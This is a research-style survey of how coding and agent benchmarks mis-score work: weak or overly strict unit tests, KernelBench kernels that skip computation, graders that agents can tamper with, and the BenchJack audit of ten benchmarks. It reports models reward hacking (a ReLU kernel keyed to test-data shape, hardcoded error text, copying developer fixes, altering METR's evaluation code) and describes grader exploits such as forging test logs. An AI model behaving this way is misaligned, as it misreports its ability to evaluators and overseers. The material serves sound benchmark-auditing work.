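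Those remaining errors matter more now that scores are high. By August 2026, the best agent on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* had reached 90.2%, and Claude Fable 5 had 86.0%. The best agent was failing about 10% of tasks, roughly the share that Epoch AI had found to be seriously faulty. Some of those faults produce false passes, and the maintainers may have fixed others since, but grader errors could easily account for a gap of a few points between leading agents.

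*SABER* (2025) found contradictory booking rules in tau-bench's airline tasks. Some retail tasks required the agent to use "the credit card" when the customer had several. The paper came with a corrected version, tau-Bench Verified. The benchmark's maintainers used the same analysis for their own release, tau3-bench, which systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* dates to March 2026. According to the project's documentation, *tau2 bench*, tau3-bench includes more than 75 task fixes, such as removing incorrect expected actions.

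Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* simply removed the faulty tasks, leaving 26 of the original 50. Some of the removed tasks had answer keys that required the agent to break the airline's policy, for instance by cancelling a flight it was not allowed to cancel. Scores are now less precise because each remaining task is worth almost four percentage points.

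## Unit tests as the reward in coding benchmarks

Software projects usually come with unit tests, short programs that each run one piece of code and check the result. The designers of coding benchmarks can reuse these tests instead of writing a new check for every task. But developers write a unit test to confirm a fix they already have, and a benchmark uses it to judge fixes they never saw.

### How SWE-bench decides that a patch passes

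SWE-bench keeps the tests for each task in two lists. FAIL_TO_PASS holds the tests that passed only after the developers' fix, and PASS_TO_PASS holds those that passed both before and after it.

The model does not receive either list. When it submits a patch, the grader adds the developers' tests to the patched code, runs them and looks up each listed test in the log.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found mistakes in the grader's log readers. Each project has its own reader, averaging 23 lines of code. Some tests in Django, a web framework, print a description on a second line, and the reader recorded that description as the test's name. One task's PASS_TO_PASS list therefore contained a test called "Regression for #9362". Repairing the readers changed the lists for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 79 patches that had passed turned out to be wrong.

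*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) points out that the grader also runs only the test files that the pull request changed. A patch passes even if it breaks something that only the project's other test files cover.

### One test that is too weak and two that are too strict

The task django-10973 concerns how Django passes a database password to another program. The new code should put the password in an environment variable, where Python accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. Their test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so a patch that skips the conversion gives the same result and passes. That patch crashes if a user's settings give the password as the number 1234. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 patches that had passed with this omission.

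Tests can also reject correct patches, as in a task from the code checker pylint. The change requested in the issue is for a diagram tool to show Python's type hints. The developers' fix added a helper function called get_annotation, and their test file imports that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue text. A patch that does the same job with a differently named helper fails with an import error before any test runs.

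OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls this a narrow test, and calls a test "wide" if it checks behavior the task doesn't ask for. Its example of a wide test comes from the algebra library SymPy, where one pull request fixed three issues in a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a modulo p. The task describes only one of them, a missing root at x = 0, but the tests cover all three, so a patch that fixes only that issue fails.

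Weak tests produce false passes, while narrow and wide tests produce false fails. Strengthening a weak test can turn it into a wide one. For example, a new test with a numeric password would reject all 25 Django patches. Yu and colleagues do not mention numeric passwords in their summary of the issue, so an engineer could reasonably call either the patches careless or the new test unfair.

### Adding tests to HumanEval and SWE-bench

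Researchers first tackled weak tests in benchmarks of short, self-contained functions. In 2023 the EvalPlus project gave HumanEval, a set of small Python problems, about 80 times as many tests. It made some of them by altering existing test inputs, for example by removing or repeating an item in a list. Suppose a function should return the median of a list but returns the larger of the two middle values when the length is even. It passes a test with [3, 1, 2], but if the 2 is removed, it returns 3 for [3, 1] when the correct answer is 2.

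This method is harder to apply to SWE-bench, where a fix can affect several files and a test may need a lot of other code to run. The first check was therefore manual. *SWE-Bench+*, a York University thesis, compared passing patches from one agent, SWE-agent with GPT-4, to the developers' fixes. It judged 24.70% of the patches suspicious because the tests were too weak to catch wrong, incomplete or irrelevant changes. For another 33.47%, the issue report revealed the solution. Removing these cases lowered the agent's score from 12.47% to 4.58%, but much of that drop comes from leaked solutions, which are not a fault of the grader.

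UTBoost automates the search for wrong patches. It uses the language model GPT-4o to write new tests for a task, then runs them on both the developers' fix and the agent's patch. If the results differ, two of the researchers review the case by hand. In one task, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values. An agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, which works only if both have the same number of them. The patch passed the original test, which had missing values in both, but failed a new test with a missing value only in x.

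Using UTBoost, Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with weak tests, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified. On those 26 tasks, the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed, or 15.7%. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because it excludes the tasks where UTBoost found no weak tests. The new tests and the repaired log readers together exposed 169 wrong patches on Verified. Amazon's agent had led the Verified leaderboard with 55.0%, ahead of devlo at 54.2%. After Amazon's agent lost seven patches and devlo lost three, the two tied at 53.6%. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, 18 of 44 agents changed rank, though none moved more than three places.

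### Patches that behave differently

Wang and colleagues retested the 877 patches that three agents had used to pass tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They ran all of each project's existing test files, instead of only those changed in the pull request. This exposed 68 wrong patches (7.8%) and lowered the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

They then had a language model write tests that pass with the developers' fix and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. The tests gave evidence that 260 patches, or 29.6%, behaved differently from the developers' fixes. In one SymPy task, the program wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a certain option was off. The agent's patch stopped this by skipping the check whenever the option was off, so the program also accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

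A patch can behave differently and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and found the issue too vague to judge the other 51. From this sample they estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates scores by 6.4 percentage points on average (6.2 in the abstract). The estimate counts none of the 51 undecided patches as wrong. If all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Most of this range comes from unclear requirements, and better tests can't narrow it until someone decides what the fix should do.

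### Writing wrong patches on purpose

SWE-ABS found far more weak tests than UTBoost. It first gives a language model, usually GPT-5, the issue, the developers' fix and the existing tests, and asks for more tests. It then finds lines related to the fix that these tests never run, and asks for tests that run them. Next, the model writes deliberately wrong patches that pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each patch is wrong, and SWE-ABS adds tests to reject the wrong ones that still pass.

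Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified. The tests rejected 2,184 patches, which came from 251 of the 500 tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and its rank fell from first to fifth, while another agent rose from 25th to 14th. UTBoost's older tests rejected only 105 of the same patches.

The deliberately wrong patches explain only part of the difference. GPT-5's tests from the initial request had already exposed false passes on 190 tasks. GPT-5 had seen the developers' fix, and it is a stronger model than GPT-4o, which UTBoost used.

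A model that is shown the fix may write tests that require the developers' particular solution. A manual review found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks. Yu and colleagues corrected them before calculating the main results, but they also report figures without those tasks. The number of rejected patches then falls from 2,184 to 1,683, so nearly a quarter of the rejections depend on tests that the team had to repair. The remaining rejections still amount to 15.2% of the patches that had passed before the new tests were added.

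| Study | Passing patches from | Judged wrong | Effect on scores | Agents that changed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SWE-Bench+* | 1 agent | 24.70% | 12.47% to 4.58%, including leaked solutions | Not applicable |
| UTBoost, Yu and colleagues | 45 agents on Verified | 169 patches | Leader down 1.4 points | 11 of 45 |
| Wang and colleagues | 3 agents on Verified | 11.0%, estimated | 6.2 or 6.4 points lower on average | Not measured |
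| SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues | 30 agents on Verified | 19.78% | 14.56 points lower on average | 30 of 30 |

The number of rank changes is a poor measure of the damage. UTBoost's tests lowered the average score of the 30 newer agents by only 0.70 points, but 24 of them changed rank because many scores were so close that having one or two patches rejected was enough to change the order. The correlation between the old and new rankings, where 1 means an unchanged order, is more informative. It was 0.98 with UTBoost's tests and 0.82 with SWE-ABS's.

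### What OpenAI's audit measured

In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified for the opposite problem, tests that reject correct solutions. The audit covered the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

The audit found flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). About 49 had narrow tests (35.5% of the sample), 26 had wide tests (18.8%) and 7 had other problems. The audit therefore mostly found tests that reject correct patches. False passes could still be common in the benchmark, because the sample was unlikely to include them. If a task's tests accept wrong patches, o3 would tend to pass it every time, and the task would be left out of the sample.

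The studies that added tests started from patches that had already passed, so they could find false passes but not false fails. Their reports that scores are too high are therefore compatible with OpenAI's report that correct work fails.

A rough calculation suggests that the two errors could almost cancel out. The top agent in the SWE-ABS study scored 62.20% after the new tests were added. If it had also written correct patches for all 82 tasks that OpenAI found to be flawed, and the tests had rejected every one, its true success rate would be 62.2 + 16.4 = 78.6%, close to its original score of 78.80%. That is an upper limit, since an unfair test doesn't mean that the agent's patch was correct. Even if the errors did cancel out for one agent, the benchmark could still rank two agents in the wrong order.

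A narrow test is less likely to wrongly reject a correct solution from a model that has seen the developers' fix in its training data than from one that has to work out its own. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model referred to edit_only as a parameter that Django had introduced around version 4.1. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, independently flagged both of OpenAI's example tasks, from pylint and SymPy.

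OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

### SWE-bench Pro in 2026

SWE-bench Pro, released by Scale AI, has 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard from SWE-bench Verified to Pro, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* cites the newer benchmark's greater difficulty. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it retracts OpenAI's recommendation of the benchmark.

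The retraction followed another audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both counts could be too low.

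If the 30% of tasks counted as broken were impossible to pass, no model could score above 70%, but the best model scored 80.3%. It must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, because their tests were too lenient or because it guessed or remembered what strict tests required.

OpenAI's two reviews disagreed most about weak tests. The engineers chose them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Yu and colleagues report a much higher figure in SWE-ABS. In 97 of the 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks they sampled, a new test rejected at least one patch that had passed, and scores fell by 16.46 points on average. Sampling only tasks that at least one agent had passed raises the figure somewhat. The definitions also differ, since SWE-ABS counts a task if even one agent's patch fails a new test, while OpenAI's reviewers counted one only if they found the existing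 tests so incomplete that the task was broken.

When Yu and colleagues collected the results, the top score was 45.89% on SWE-bench Pro and 78.80% on SWE-bench Verified. Pro's tasks were much harder, but its tests were no better at catching wrong patches. Both benchmarks take their tests from pull requests, so using harder issues doesn't solve this problem.

### When the reward is speed

Some coding benchmarks also reward fast programs, so one false pass can add far more to the score than a single task normally would. In *KernelBench* (2025), a model writes GPU kernels, small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. Each task includes a working version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The grader runs both versions on random inputs, checks that the outputs match, and divides PyTorch's running time by the kernel's to get the speedup.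 In the original results, fewer than 15% of generated kernels were faster than PyTorch.

A kernel that skips part of the calculation is usually faster, so the grader rewards the omission if the correctness check misses it. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs were all between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked for the shape of the test data and returned the data unchanged. The grader accepted the kernel and recorded a speedup of 374 times.

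How much a false result distorts the overall score depends on the measure. KernelBench measures the share of tasks on which a kernel is correct and beats a chosen speedup, so the ReLU kernel adds at most one task to the count. Zhang and colleagues use the geometric mean of the speedups. If the other 99 kernels in a set of 100 were exactly as fast as PyTorch, the false result would raise the mean to 374^(1/100) = 1.06, an apparent gain of 6%.

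Zhang and colleagues added tests with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, and the −1 test catches the ReLU kernel. They also turned on TF32 for the PyTorch code that kernels are compared against. TF32 is a faster, slightly less precise way to multiply matrices, which PyTorch users can switch on with one line of code. KernelBench had left it off, so a kernel could appear fast just by using it. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

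| GPT-5.5's average speedup | Original evaluation | One change | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, single operations | 1.37 | 1.17 with the new tests | 0.90 |
| Level 2, chains of operations | 1.67 | 0.88 with TF32 switched on | 0.85 |

Weak correctness checks account for a noticeable part of the drop in level 1 but very little of the drop in level 2. Most of the false speedup came from the slow baseline, which is an evaluation setting, not a bug in the grader.

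### Why KernelBench accepted wrong kernels

Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so KernelBench cannot require identical outputs. Its original check allowed an error of 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros passed whenever the correct answers were all between −0.01 and 0.01. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI abilities, removed such tasks, as well as tasks whose outputs hardly changed with the input. One of these took the mean of a softmax, an operation that turns a list of n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1. The mean is always 1/n, so a kernel can return that constant without reading the data.

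METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench's first three levels. The benchmark's designers then repaired many of the faulty tasks instead of deleting them, according to Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*. They kept some that METR had objected to, arguing that real programs contain similar operations. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still had to exclude three tasks whose correct answer is always zero.

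Another fault arose because the grader ran the PyTorch version before the kernel. PyTorch reuses memory that a program no longer needs, so the memory allocated for the kernel's output could still hold the right answer. *Kevin* (2025), which used KernelBench to train a model, reports that a kernel could calculate only part of the output and still pass, because the rest was already there. In the extreme case, a kernel that did nothing passed. METR attributed one suspiciously fast result to this fault. A kernel could pass this way even if the model had not intended to copy the answer.

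Researchers disagree about how general a kernel has to be. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* treats KernelBench's fixed input shapes and memory layouts as a fault. To estimate the effect, the team took three kernels for each level 1 task, had the language model o3-mini look for flaws and write tests, and checked the tests by hand. Zhang and colleagues deliberately keep the shapes fixed, because writing a kernel for one shape is a legitimate way to make it fast. Both positions make sense, but the benchmark has to tell the model which one applies. Otherwise, readers of the score could count a kernel that works only for the tested shape as either a false pass or a correct answer.

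The choice of requirements can change most of a grader's verdicts. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) applied a stricter set of checks to 2,638 kernels and rejected 1,487 (60%) of the 2,472 that KernelBench's original check accepted. With the allowed error reduced from 0.01 to 0.0001, KernelBench's check still accepted 1,263 kernels that the stricter verifier rejected. A smaller tolerance can't catch a fault that doesn't appear on the inputs the grader tries.

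The timing can be wrong too. Dozens of the original tasks finished in a few millionths of a second, so starting the kernel could take longer than the calculation. KernelBench's designers enlarged the inputs, which lengthened the ReLU task, for example, from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. They also suggest comparing each result with the shortest time the hardware allows. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion a second at the precision in their example. An ordinary correct kernel therefore needs at least 0.138 milliseconds, and a faster time means that the kernel skipped work or the clock was wrong.

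*The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) proposes replacing the random tests with formal proofs and presents proved versions of all 100 level 1 tasks, written almost entirely by AI coding agents. A proof covers every input the specification allows, so the ReLU shortcut could not pass if the specification included negative numbers. Someone still has to write that specification and decide which shapes and how much rounding error to allow.

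## Graders that the agent's own actions can alter

Even perfect tests are useless if the agent can change their results. SWE-bench's grader tests the agent's patch in a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and reads the results from the log. It restores the developers' test files before running them, but leaves any other files the patch added. Code in the patch runs alongside the tests, so it can turn every reported failure into a pass.

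### The trust boundary

A trust boundary separates data that the agent can change from data that the grader can rely on. The agent's work has to cross this boundary to be graded, but the agent should not be able to change the tests, the reference answers, the grading code or the recorded result. If it can change any of them, a high score may reflect that change rather than the quality of its work.

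An agent that overwrites the result whenever it would have failed has a false-pass rate of 1 in the formula for the measured success rate. If the grader never rejects correct work, this agent scores 100% whatever its true ability. An agent that truly succeeds 60% of the time and overwrites a tenth of its failures scores 64%, which would not look suspicious. Running a do-nothing agent or a reference solution doesn't reveal the problem, because neither interferes with the grader.

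### Eight classes of flaw and their repairs

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews known cases of reward hacking, sorts their causes into eight classes, and turns those classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers.

| Class | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | SWE-bench Verified runs the patch and the tests in one container | Run the grader elsewhere and copy the agent's work to it |
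| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena's public code repository contains 5,000 questions with their answers | Keep the answers off the agent's machine and restrict its internet access |
| Code execution in the grader | AgentBench's grader can run an agent's answer as program code | Use a parser that accepts only data |
| Prompt injection | WebArena inserts the agent's answer into the judge's prompt with nothing to mark it off | Mark off the answer and check the verdict against fixed rules |
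| Weak string matching | WebArena accepts a long answer that happens to contain the right word | Require exact or nearly exact matches for short answers |
| Gaps in the grading logic | MLE-bench does not count a crash in the scoring code as a failure | Check the content on every path and count errors as failures |
| Trusting untrusted output | FrontierSWE reads the score from a file that the agent can write | Calculate the result outside the agent's environment |
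| Excessive permissions | AgentBench gives one container administrator rights that its tasks don't need | Grant only what the task requires |

Weak string matching and logic gaps commonly cause false passes, and an agent can benefit from them without altering the grader. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark by themselves, but they make other flaws worse. In AgentBench, an answer that the grader runs as code could take over the whole host machine.

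The classes overlap, so the counts for each class are only a rough guide. Wang and colleagues use the SWE-bench Verified flaw as their example of an isolation failure, but in their results they list it under trusting untrusted output.

### How BenchJack audits a benchmark

The same team built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent through a three-stage audit. Their experiments used Anthropic's Claude Code.

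In the first stage, reconnaissance, the auditor reads the benchmark's code, finds the scoring functions and task files, and maps each point where data from the tested agent reaches the grader. In the second stage, the flaw scan, it looks for all eight classes of flaw, with help from programs that search code for risky patterns. It records each flaw's location, severity and affected tasks.

In the third stage, the auditor writes an exploit, a program designed to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks. It runs the exploit, studies the tasks that still fail and tries again. A script of prepared responses replaces the tested language model, so the experiment does not depend on whether a model cheats. The exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way and cannot change the benchmark's files beforehand. It may use only information and actions that a model would have during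 an evaluation.

### Near-perfect scores without solving a task

Wang and colleagues audited ten benchmarks. They then had a second coding agent repair the flaws and ran BenchJack again on the repaired versions.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks exploited at first | Tasks exploited after one round of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 500 of 500 | 400 (80%) |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | 731 of 731 | 171 (23%) |
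| FrontierSWE | Long programming projects | 17 of 17 | 17 (100%) |
| MLE-bench | Machine-learning competitions | 74 of 75 | 74 (99%) |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 79 of 88 | 79 (90%) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 241 of 241 | 228 (95%) |
| OSWorld | Desktop software | 369 of 369 | 29 (8%) |
| WebArena | Websites | 812 of 812 | 52 (6%) |
| NetArena | Network management | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 (69%) |
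| AgentBench | Mixed | 300 of 903 | 135 (15%) |

The first round of exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception was AgentBench, where the exploit worked on all 300 tasks in one set of database questions but on no others. The paper lists 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in its overview but 241 in its detailed results.

The flaw scan reported 219 flaws. Most affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how much of a benchmark an agent could exploit. Isolation failures and trusted output were less common than some other classes, but at least one of the two was a main cause of the exploit in six of the ten benchmarks. Running an exploit confirms only the flaws it uses, so the scan is the only evidence for most of the 219.

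Some of the exploits also seem to break the team's own rules. In WebArena, the script that replaced the agent's language model also answered the grader's calls to the judge and returned a verdict that the answers were correct. An agent in a real evaluation could not do that, so 812 of 812 overstates how many tasks a model could exploit. The MLE-bench exploit downloaded the original competition data, although the rules forbid cheating with downloaded files. A real agent with internet access could have done the same.

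A low exploit rate can also reflect the limits of the auditor. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, April 2026) describes an earlier audit from Berkeley whose exploits scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks and 73% on OSWorld. A month later, BenchJack reached 100% on OSWorld.

### Why some repairs failed

Almost all the original exploits stopped working after the first round of repairs, but BenchJack usually found new ones. The repairs cut the exploit rate by more than half on only four benchmarks: SWE-bench Pro, OSWorld, WebArena and AgentBench. The team repeated the cycle of repair and attack on these four. After three rounds, the rate was below 10% on all of them, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any task in OSWorld or WebArena. The paper describes this as a fall from near 100%, although AgentBench started at 33%.

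The repairs worked best where the agent could not write the data that the grader read. In FrontierSWE, SkillsBench and Terminal-Bench, the agent has administrator rights in the container where the tests later run, so it can tamper with whatever a repair adds there. Terminal-Bench's repair marked the start and end of the test output with a secret random code. The agent couldn't guess the code, but it could replace the program that ran the tests, so that false results appeared between genuine markers.

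The same problem remained in part of SWE-bench Pro. Repairs to the benchmark cut off network access, made the grader's files read-only and moved the program that reads the test log out of the container. No exploit then worked on the 465 tasks from non-Python projects. BenchJack still exploited 171 of the other 266 tasks, because the agent's code ran together with the tests and could write false results into the log.

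MLE-bench takes its test data from public competitions on the website Kaggle, and many rows keep their original identifiers, so an agent can look up the answers online. To prevent this, the designers would have to cut off the agent's internet access or remove the identifiers and anything else that links the rows to the public data. Moving the grader to another machine would not help, because the answers would still be online.

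For most of the other benchmarks, the remedy is to run the grader in a new container and copy in only the agent's work. Coding tests are harder to protect because they have to run the agent's code. The grader can run that code in a separate process and compare its output with answers kept outside that process. A fix like this protected at least one SkillsBench task.

The repairs can also reject correct work. MLE-bench's repaired grader awards a gold medal only for a score above the gold threshold. In one competition the threshold is the perfect score of 1.0, so nobody can win gold. A repair to OSWorld gives a zero on every task whose expected result comes from the virtual machine that the agent controls. This lowers the exploit rate partly by making those tasks impossible. The experiment counted exploited tasks but not the correct solutions that no longer passed, so it would be useful to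 run the reference solutions after each repair.

### Fixes copied from the repository's history

IQuestLab first reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified for its coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1. That score is the clearest case of a published result raised by such a flaw.

aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1* explains that IQuestLab had used outdated container images, which let its model see each project's later history, including the developers' fix. Wang and colleagues, citing a report on the model's GitHub page, write that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying that fix. IQuestLab reran the test in the official environment and published a corrected score of 76.2%.

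The original score of 81.4% is 407 of the 500 tasks, so the model copied about 100 answers. The corrected score is 381 tasks, only 26 fewer. If the model's results on the other tasks stayed about the same, it solved roughly three-quarters of the copied tasks when it could no longer look up the fix.

Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own coding models, found the same behaviour in a much newer model. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an auditing agent that read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without seeing which had passed. In 57% of the runs, the model found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

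Cursor then hid the history until scoring and blocked internet access, except for installing software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix for about 55% of the benchmark's tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points, so here too it could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

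On another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the restrictions reversed a ranking. Composer 2.5 had led Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3%, but under the restrictions it trailed by 71.6% to 76.1%.

These drops may slightly overstate the effect of copying, because blocking the internet also removes documentation that an honest programmer would use. They also depend on the prompt. Jain notes that models tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor's container images predated SWE-bench's fix for the history leak, but that fix would not stop a model from searching the web. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup that prevents both kinds of copying, with no network access and no project history after the date of the issue.

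A copied fix works, so accepting it was not a grading error. But the score was misleading, because readers take it to measure how well a model can repair software by itself. Cursor also found an agent that had obtained hidden test files and hardcoded the error text the tests checked for. Hardcoding that text can pass the tests without fixing the bug.

### Models that tampered with METR's tests

According to Wang and colleagues, METR found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reward-hacked in more than 30% of evaluation runs. The models' methods included inspecting the running evaluation program and replacing parts of it.

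That rate probably does not apply to all of METR's tests. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small independent replication, says that the unusually high rates were on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The rate probably varied within RE-Bench too, because the replication describes one task, making a training script run faster, as the most hackable.

Asking a model to avoid reward hacking may not help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026), which discusses METR's findings, lists a reward-hacking rate of 80% with the original prompt and 95% when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended.

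Comparisons between models can depend on how evaluators score runs in which a model manipulated the evaluation code. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need to complete tasks that the model completes about half the time. The news site gentic.news reports that if METR counts such runs as successes, GPT-5.4's time horizon rises to about 13 hours, longer than Claude Opus 4.6's.

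### Exploits and ordinary leaderboard scores

An exploit built by an auditor does not show that ordinary leaderboard scores are false. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe models using their exploits in normal evaluations, and that models might struggle to create them. BenchJack had read the grading code and was instructed to beat it, whereas an agent in an ordinary run is trying to fix a bug and often can't see the grader. The 100% exploit rate on SWE-bench Verified therefore does not measure how far a published score of, say, 79% is from the truth.

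The observed cases only partly answer this objection. IQuest-Coder-V1 and Opus 4.8 copied answers in evaluations meant to measure their ability, and METR's tests show that models sometimes also alter the grader. But the measured effects on scores were far smaller than BenchJack's exploit rates. They were about 5 points for IQuest-Coder-V1, 14 for Opus 4.8 and 21 for Composer 2.5, and all three came mainly from copied fixes. None of these sources measures how much tampering with the grader has raised scores on a public coding leaderboard.

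The effect also differs between models, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not restore the right order. At their highest settings on SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 lost 0.3, 4.3 and 9.1 points under Cursor's restrictions. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost 3.8 and 3.4 points, so newer models do not always lose more. To correct the scores, evaluators have to close the loophole and run each model again.

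## How faulty rewards entered published comparisons and were corrected

Cursor could close the loopholes in its coding tests and rerun every model because it had produced all the scores in its comparison. But many results tables mix new runs with scores from older papers. *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that 91% of those with experiments measured performance on benchmarks. A faulty or altered reward can enter a benchmark comparison through a copied score, copied code or a stored dataset.

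### Two reward functions called Meta-World

Meta-World is a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or moving an object to a goal. Researchers train one agent on a set of 10 tasks (MT10) or on all 50 (MT50) and report its average success rate.

*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) reports that a second set of rewards, V2, overwrote the original set, V1, "at some point", and describes the benchmark's history as full of undocumented changes. Citing the original Meta-World paper doesn't show which rewards were used, because its conference version used V1 and a later revision used V2.

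The benchmark's designers had adapted the V1 rewards from a single function written for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. It rewarded the arm for moving the gripper above the object, lowering it, closing it, lifting the object over any wall and carrying it to the goal. The designers removed some of these steps for simpler tasks. The code also stored whether the gripper had already closed on the object, so the same visible state could earn different rewards. The V1 rewards for some tasks were misspecified, because an agent could maximise them and still rarely succeed.

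The V2 rewards are mostly separate functions for the 50 tasks. Each function gives every condition, such as having the object in the gripper, a value between 0 and 1 for how nearly the agent meets it. To require two conditions at once, it usually combines their values a and b with a formula called the Hamacher product:

ab / (a + b − ab)

If both values are 0.5, the result is 0.33. If a is 1, the result is b, so a condition that the agent has fully met no longer affects the reward. The code multiplies the final result by 10.

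The V1 and V2 rewards differ greatly in scale. On the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward for a step starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 when the agent succeeds, while the V2 reward goes from 0 to 10. V1 rewards also varied more between tasks, which can cause a single network trained on all of them to learn the tasks with small rewards poorly. Such a network typically minimises squared prediction errors, so if one task's rewards are ten times larger than another's, the same percentage error counts a hundred times as much.

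Meta-World papers report success rates, so the reward affects their scores only through what the agent learns. In Ant, someone could estimate the effect of a missing penalty by subtracting the penalty from the return, while a Meta-World agent trained on V1 has to be retrained on V2 to find out what it would score.

### The same algorithms on both rewards

McLean and colleagues did that retraining with their own implementations of five multi-task algorithms, using the settings from the original papers. They trained each algorithm with ten random seeds on each reward set, tested every agent on 50 goal positions per task, and reported the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results.

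The table shows the three algorithms they give full figures for. Soft Modularization combines small network modules in different proportions for each task. PaCo gives each task its own mixture of shared network weights. MOORE combines several networks and forces their outputs to be dissimilar.

| Algorithm and task set | Reward behind the published score | Published score | Rerun on V1 | Rerun on V2 |
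|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization, MT10 | V1 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo, MT10 | V2 | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE, MT10 | V2 | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |
| Soft Modularization, MT50 | V1 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo, MT50 | V2 | 57.3 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE, MT50 | V2 | 72.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

In the published scores, MOORE beats Soft Modularization by 16.9 points on ten tasks. When both train on the V2 rewards, Soft Modularization leads by 1.7 points. In the reruns, switching Soft Modularization from the V1 to the V2 rewards raised its score by 13.5 points, so the difference in rewards can account for most of the published gap.

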